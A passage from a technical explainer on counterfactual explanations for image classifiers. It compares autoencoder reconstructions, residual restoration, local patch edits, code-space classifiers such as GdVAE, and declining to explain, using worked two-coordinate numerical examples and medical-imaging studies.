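Their numerical measure didn't reflect this. The main text reports that longer codes gave more overlap between the heat maps and the areas experts had marked, but the appendix, which uses ten X-rays, finds no strong trend. Developers therefore can't use these results to choose a code length. Late in training, overlap fell while reconstruction kept improving. Cohen and colleagues suggest that learning the smallest details makes the main features harder to control.

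However, there is a general reason to expect some trade-off. A short code restricts the search to changes the decoder has learned to produce. As the code approaches the length of the image, this restriction weakens, and the search becomes more like the pixel search that creates speckle.

A diffusion autoencoder splits an image into a short code, which describes the overall content, and a noise map as large as the image, which records the rest. The program obtains the map by running the denoising steps in reverse, starting from the original image. Running them forwards with the same code and map gives back nearly the same image. This is how the model of Atad and colleagues could reproduce vertebrae more closely than StyleGAN2. An edit changes the short code and usually keeps the map. Because the program computed that map for the old content, some old detail may survive the edit or appear distorted.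 The size of the reconstruction error therefore doesn't predict how good the edited image will be.

Invertible models go further by making D(E(x)) = x, apart from rounding. They can do this because every layer can be undone and the code has as many numbers as the image. *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)* (Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues, 2024) names ECINN as a counterfactual method of this kind. With exact inversion, the residual and the score gap are zero, so the label can't change before the search. Any edit that reaches the decision boundary also starts from the original image rather than an altered reconstruction.

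Exact inversion doesn't make the edit short or meaningful. For instance, a code that is just the image itself is invertible, but searching it is the same as searching pixels. A more useful code for the two-coordinate example might divide x₁ by its standard deviation, giving z = (x₁/2, x₂). The score is then z₂ − z₁, and a search that follows the gradient changes z₁ and z₂ by equal amounts. Starting from A or from B = (−1, 0.6), it reaches the threshold of 0.5 with an edit of (0.6, −0.3) in the original coordinates. This is a correct counterfactual, but it is 25% longer than the shortest edit, (0.24, −0.48), and it changes x₁ more than x₂, even though the classifier gives x₂ twice the weight.

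The guarantee also requires every step from image to code and back to be invertible. PLACE applies an invertible network to an autoencoder's codes, but the autoencoder itself still loses information.

### Putting the residual back

An autoencoder's reconstruction can also stay imperfect if the program adds the lost part back to every picture it tests. The search then scores

x + D(z′) − D(z)

instead of D(z′). At the start, z′ equals z, so the two decoded pictures cancel and the classifier scores the original.

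The program has to add the residual during the search. Adding it afterwards would only apply the edit found for B's reconstruction to B itself, and that edit is too small to change B's label.

With the residual included from the start, the search continues until the restored point itself reaches the threshold:

| | B | A |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (−1, 0.6), scores 1.1 | (1, 1.6), scores 1.1 |
| Reconstruction | (−0.875, 0.3), scores 0.7375 | (0.875, 0.8), scores 0.3625 |
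| Residual | (−0.125, 0.3) | (0.125, 0.8) |
| Shortest edit | (0.24, −0.48) | (0.24, −0.48) |
| Decoded point after the edit | (−0.635, −0.18), scores 0.1375 | (1.115, 0.32), scores −0.2375 |
| Restored point after the edit | (−0.76, 0.12), scores 0.5 | (1.24, 1.12), scores 0.5 |

Both edits are now correct. A also gets an explanation, whereas a search from its reconstruction stopped immediately and produced none. This requires one addition per step and no retraining.

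Restoring the residual corrects the starting point but doesn't expand the range of outputs the decoder can produce. At β = 2, the search can still change only x₁, and it reaches the boundary with an edit of (1.2, 0), more than twice as long as necessary. Even at β = 1, a search that follows the gradient in the code still changes x₁ more than x₂, and ends with an edit of about (0.76, −0.22).

In images, the residual can also leave traces of something the edit was meant to remove. Suppose a photograph shows someone wearing glasses. A pixel on the dark frame has a brightness of 0.1, and the skin around it has 0.7. The autoencoder draws the frame too faintly, at 0.3. An edit that removes the glasses raises the decoded pixel to 0.7, but the restored picture has

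0.1 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.5

Removing the glasses would leave a grey outline of them on bare skin. The better the decoder draws an object, the more completely an edit can remove it. If the decoder draws the edge of a flattened 9's loop at only 0.05 instead of 1, removing it leaves a stroke of brightness 0.95. Moving an object causes a similar problem. If the edit enlarges a heart, the residual keeps details of the old outline where it was.

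The classifier may respond to these traces. The final picture still has the requested label, because the search scored it with the traces included, but the search may have made a larger edit to overcome them. Some sums also fall outside the allowed brightness range. If the program clips them to between 0 and 1, it should do so before each call to the classifier. Otherwise, the picture the user sees may score differently from the one the search accepted.

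Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well this correction works for trained image classifiers. A simple comparison would be to run the same search with and without the residual, then count how many edits change the label when applied to the original image and how many pictures show obvious traces.

### Changing only part of the original

Traces arise because the program adds old detail to a region that the edit has changed. The program can avoid them by replacing the whole region and leaving the rest of the original untouched. But pasting in part of a reconstruction can also change the label before any edit is made. If a program takes A's x₂ from the reconstruction and keeps the original x₁, the result is (1, 0.8), which scores 0.3 and is negative. An unedited patch should therefore go through the same test as an unedited reconstruction.

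Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, dispense with the decoder. Their method starts from a scan that the classifier labels healthy and looks for a small change that makes it output "diseased":

1. Find the most similar image that the classifier labels diseased.
2. Look up a precomputed explanation of that image, a minimal set of pixels that keeps the label when a neutral value covers all the others. A stricter version also requires the label to change when only those pixels are covered.
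3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy scan, at the location of the explanation or at a place that a clinician chooses.
4. Move the pixels in the rectangle step by step towards brightness values from the explanation, and run the classifier after each step.
5. If the picture reaches a distance limit without changing class, try a larger rectangle. If none works, return nothing.

The method changes only the pixels inside a rectangle. In one example, the classifier had missed a tumour on a brain scan, and a small patch was enough to make it output "tumour". Because the method starts from the original image, it can't correct the classifier's mistake before explaining it.

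Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled healthy. With the stricter explanations, it changed the label of 85% of the brain scans within a perceptual distance of 0.25, and 67% of the skin pictures within 0.48. They compared it with a generative adversarial network (GAN) method and with MoPaDi, which uses a diffusion autoencoder. Both could also change the label, but usually by changing the picture much more. None of the GAN's brain scans met even the loosest limit on pixel distance from the original, which 99% of pairs of scans in the dataset would have met. Some of MoPaDi's pictures appeared to show a different sample.

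These results favour local edits when the aim is to stay close to the original. But the generative methods ran with default settings on small datasets, which may have disadvantaged them. On the skin pictures, they also succeeded more often once the distance limit was loose. The experiment didn't compare the classifier's labels for originals and unedited reconstructions, so it can't show how much of the extra distance came from reconstruction.

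The patch also doesn't have to look like a tumour. The method takes brightness values from a diseased image but not their arrangement, so the result may be closer to an adversarial example than to a sign of disease. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to audit the classifier, and a diagnosis based on a meaningless patch is a fault worth finding. They leave it to future work to test whether clinicians find the pictures useful.

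As published, the algorithm smooths the patch after the classifier has accepted it and doesn't run the classifier again. Smoothing could move the picture back across the decision boundary, so the algorithm should run the classifier again after smoothing, before anyone relies on the output.

### Classifying the code instead of the image

The mismatch disappears if the classifier takes the code as input instead of the image. In *Clarity*, Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022) train a group of classifiers directly on a variational autoencoder's codes and average their outputs. The decision on x depends only on E(x), and the search starts from that same code, so there is no score gap. The search also doesn't have to run the decoder at each step, which made calculating its gradients up to ten times as fast.

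They proposed this because searches with an ordinary image classifier produced poor pictures even on MNIST. In one case, a search for a 1 that started from a 5 ended with a symbol that resembled no digit, although the classifier gave it at least a 99% probability of being a 1. To find out why, they moved in a straight line between the codes of two digits and plotted the classifiers' outputs. Image classifiers switched abruptly from one class to the other, so a search could reach a probability near 100% while the picture was still ambiguous. Classifiers trained on codes changed more gradually. This is a convincing explanation for the examples they show. A single classifier trained on codes still produced an ambiguous 1 from the 5, so they combine several.

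GdVAE, from Haselhoff and colleagues, trains the autoencoder and the classifier together. Each class has a prototype, an average code that the decoder can display, and the label depends on how close a code is to each prototype. For two classes, the decision is linear in the code:

f(z) = wᵀz + b

The label changes at f(z) = 0. The shortest change to the code that gives any desired value δ therefore has a formula, and no search is necessary:

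z′ = z + w (δ − f(z)) / ‖w‖²

If f(z) is 2 and the squared length of w is 4, reaching the boundary means subtracting half of w from the code.

A user sees the decoded picture D(z′), not the code z′, and encoding that picture again may give a slightly different code and a different label. Haselhoff and colleagues add a training penalty to keep the classifier's output for the decoded counterfactual close to the requested value. The test of agreement is therefore still useful, but it should come last, by encoding and classifying the picture that the user will see.

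The encoder still discards information, and that loss now affects the decision. In the two-coordinate example at β = 2, the code contains nothing about x₂. A new classifier that has only A's first coordinate, x₁ = 1, labels A negative because 16% of points with that value are positive. The explanation would match the decision, but the decision would be wrong. An unusual input that used to get a misleading explanation may instead get an incorrect label.

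Theobald and colleagues state that their method can't be used to debug an outside classifier. The method is acceptable when nobody has chosen a classifier yet, the code-based classifier is accurate enough on both typical and unusual inputs, and that classifier will make the actual decisions. Under these conditions, a hospital could choose one for a new screening programme. It couldn't use that classifier to find out why last year's system missed a tumour, and a bank couldn't use one to justify a refusal that came from a different program. Training the new classifier to imitate the old one would help only as far as tests on original inputs show that the two agree, and even then they might agree for different reasons.

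### Declining to explain

A program can withhold the explanation if the classifier changes its label or the score gap exceeds a set limit. This needs no new model, and it keeps users from receiving an explanation already found to be about another decision. Kelly and colleagues' method similarly withholds an explanation when it finds no acceptable edit.

Declining to explain images that fail the test lowers coverage, mostly for unusual inputs. Suppose 2% of 900 typical images fail, along with 30% of 100 unusual ones. The program then declines 48 explanations, 30 of them for unusual images. The people behind the unusual images are fifteen times as likely as the others to get no explanation, although the overall refusal rate of 4.8% may seem acceptable. If the unusual images come from older scanners or patients with rare diseases, the refusals will be concentrated among particular hospitals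 or patients. Developers should therefore report coverage separately for such groups.

Refusals can also be more common among the classifier's mistakes. In Bertrand and Cardei's mammograms, the classifiers gave about 183 of 520 lesions the wrong label, benign or malignant. Reconstruction by the VQ-VAE-GAN changed 35 of these wrong labels and 35 of the 337 correct ones. A program that refused to explain any decision whose label changed would have withheld explanations for 19% of the mistakes but only 10% of the correct decisions. An auditor who studied only the remaining explanations would see the classifier as somewhat better than it is.

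A stricter limit on the score gap makes the surviving explanations more trustworthy but leaves more people without one, so a refusal shouldn't end the process. The program can report that the autoencoder couldn't represent the image well enough, then offer a method that works on the original, such as a gradient map, a test that covers parts of the image, or a local edit. These methods have their own weaknesses, including speckle and patches that people can't interpret, but they apply to the image the user asked about. If none of them gives a usable answer, a person can examine the original without an automated explanation.
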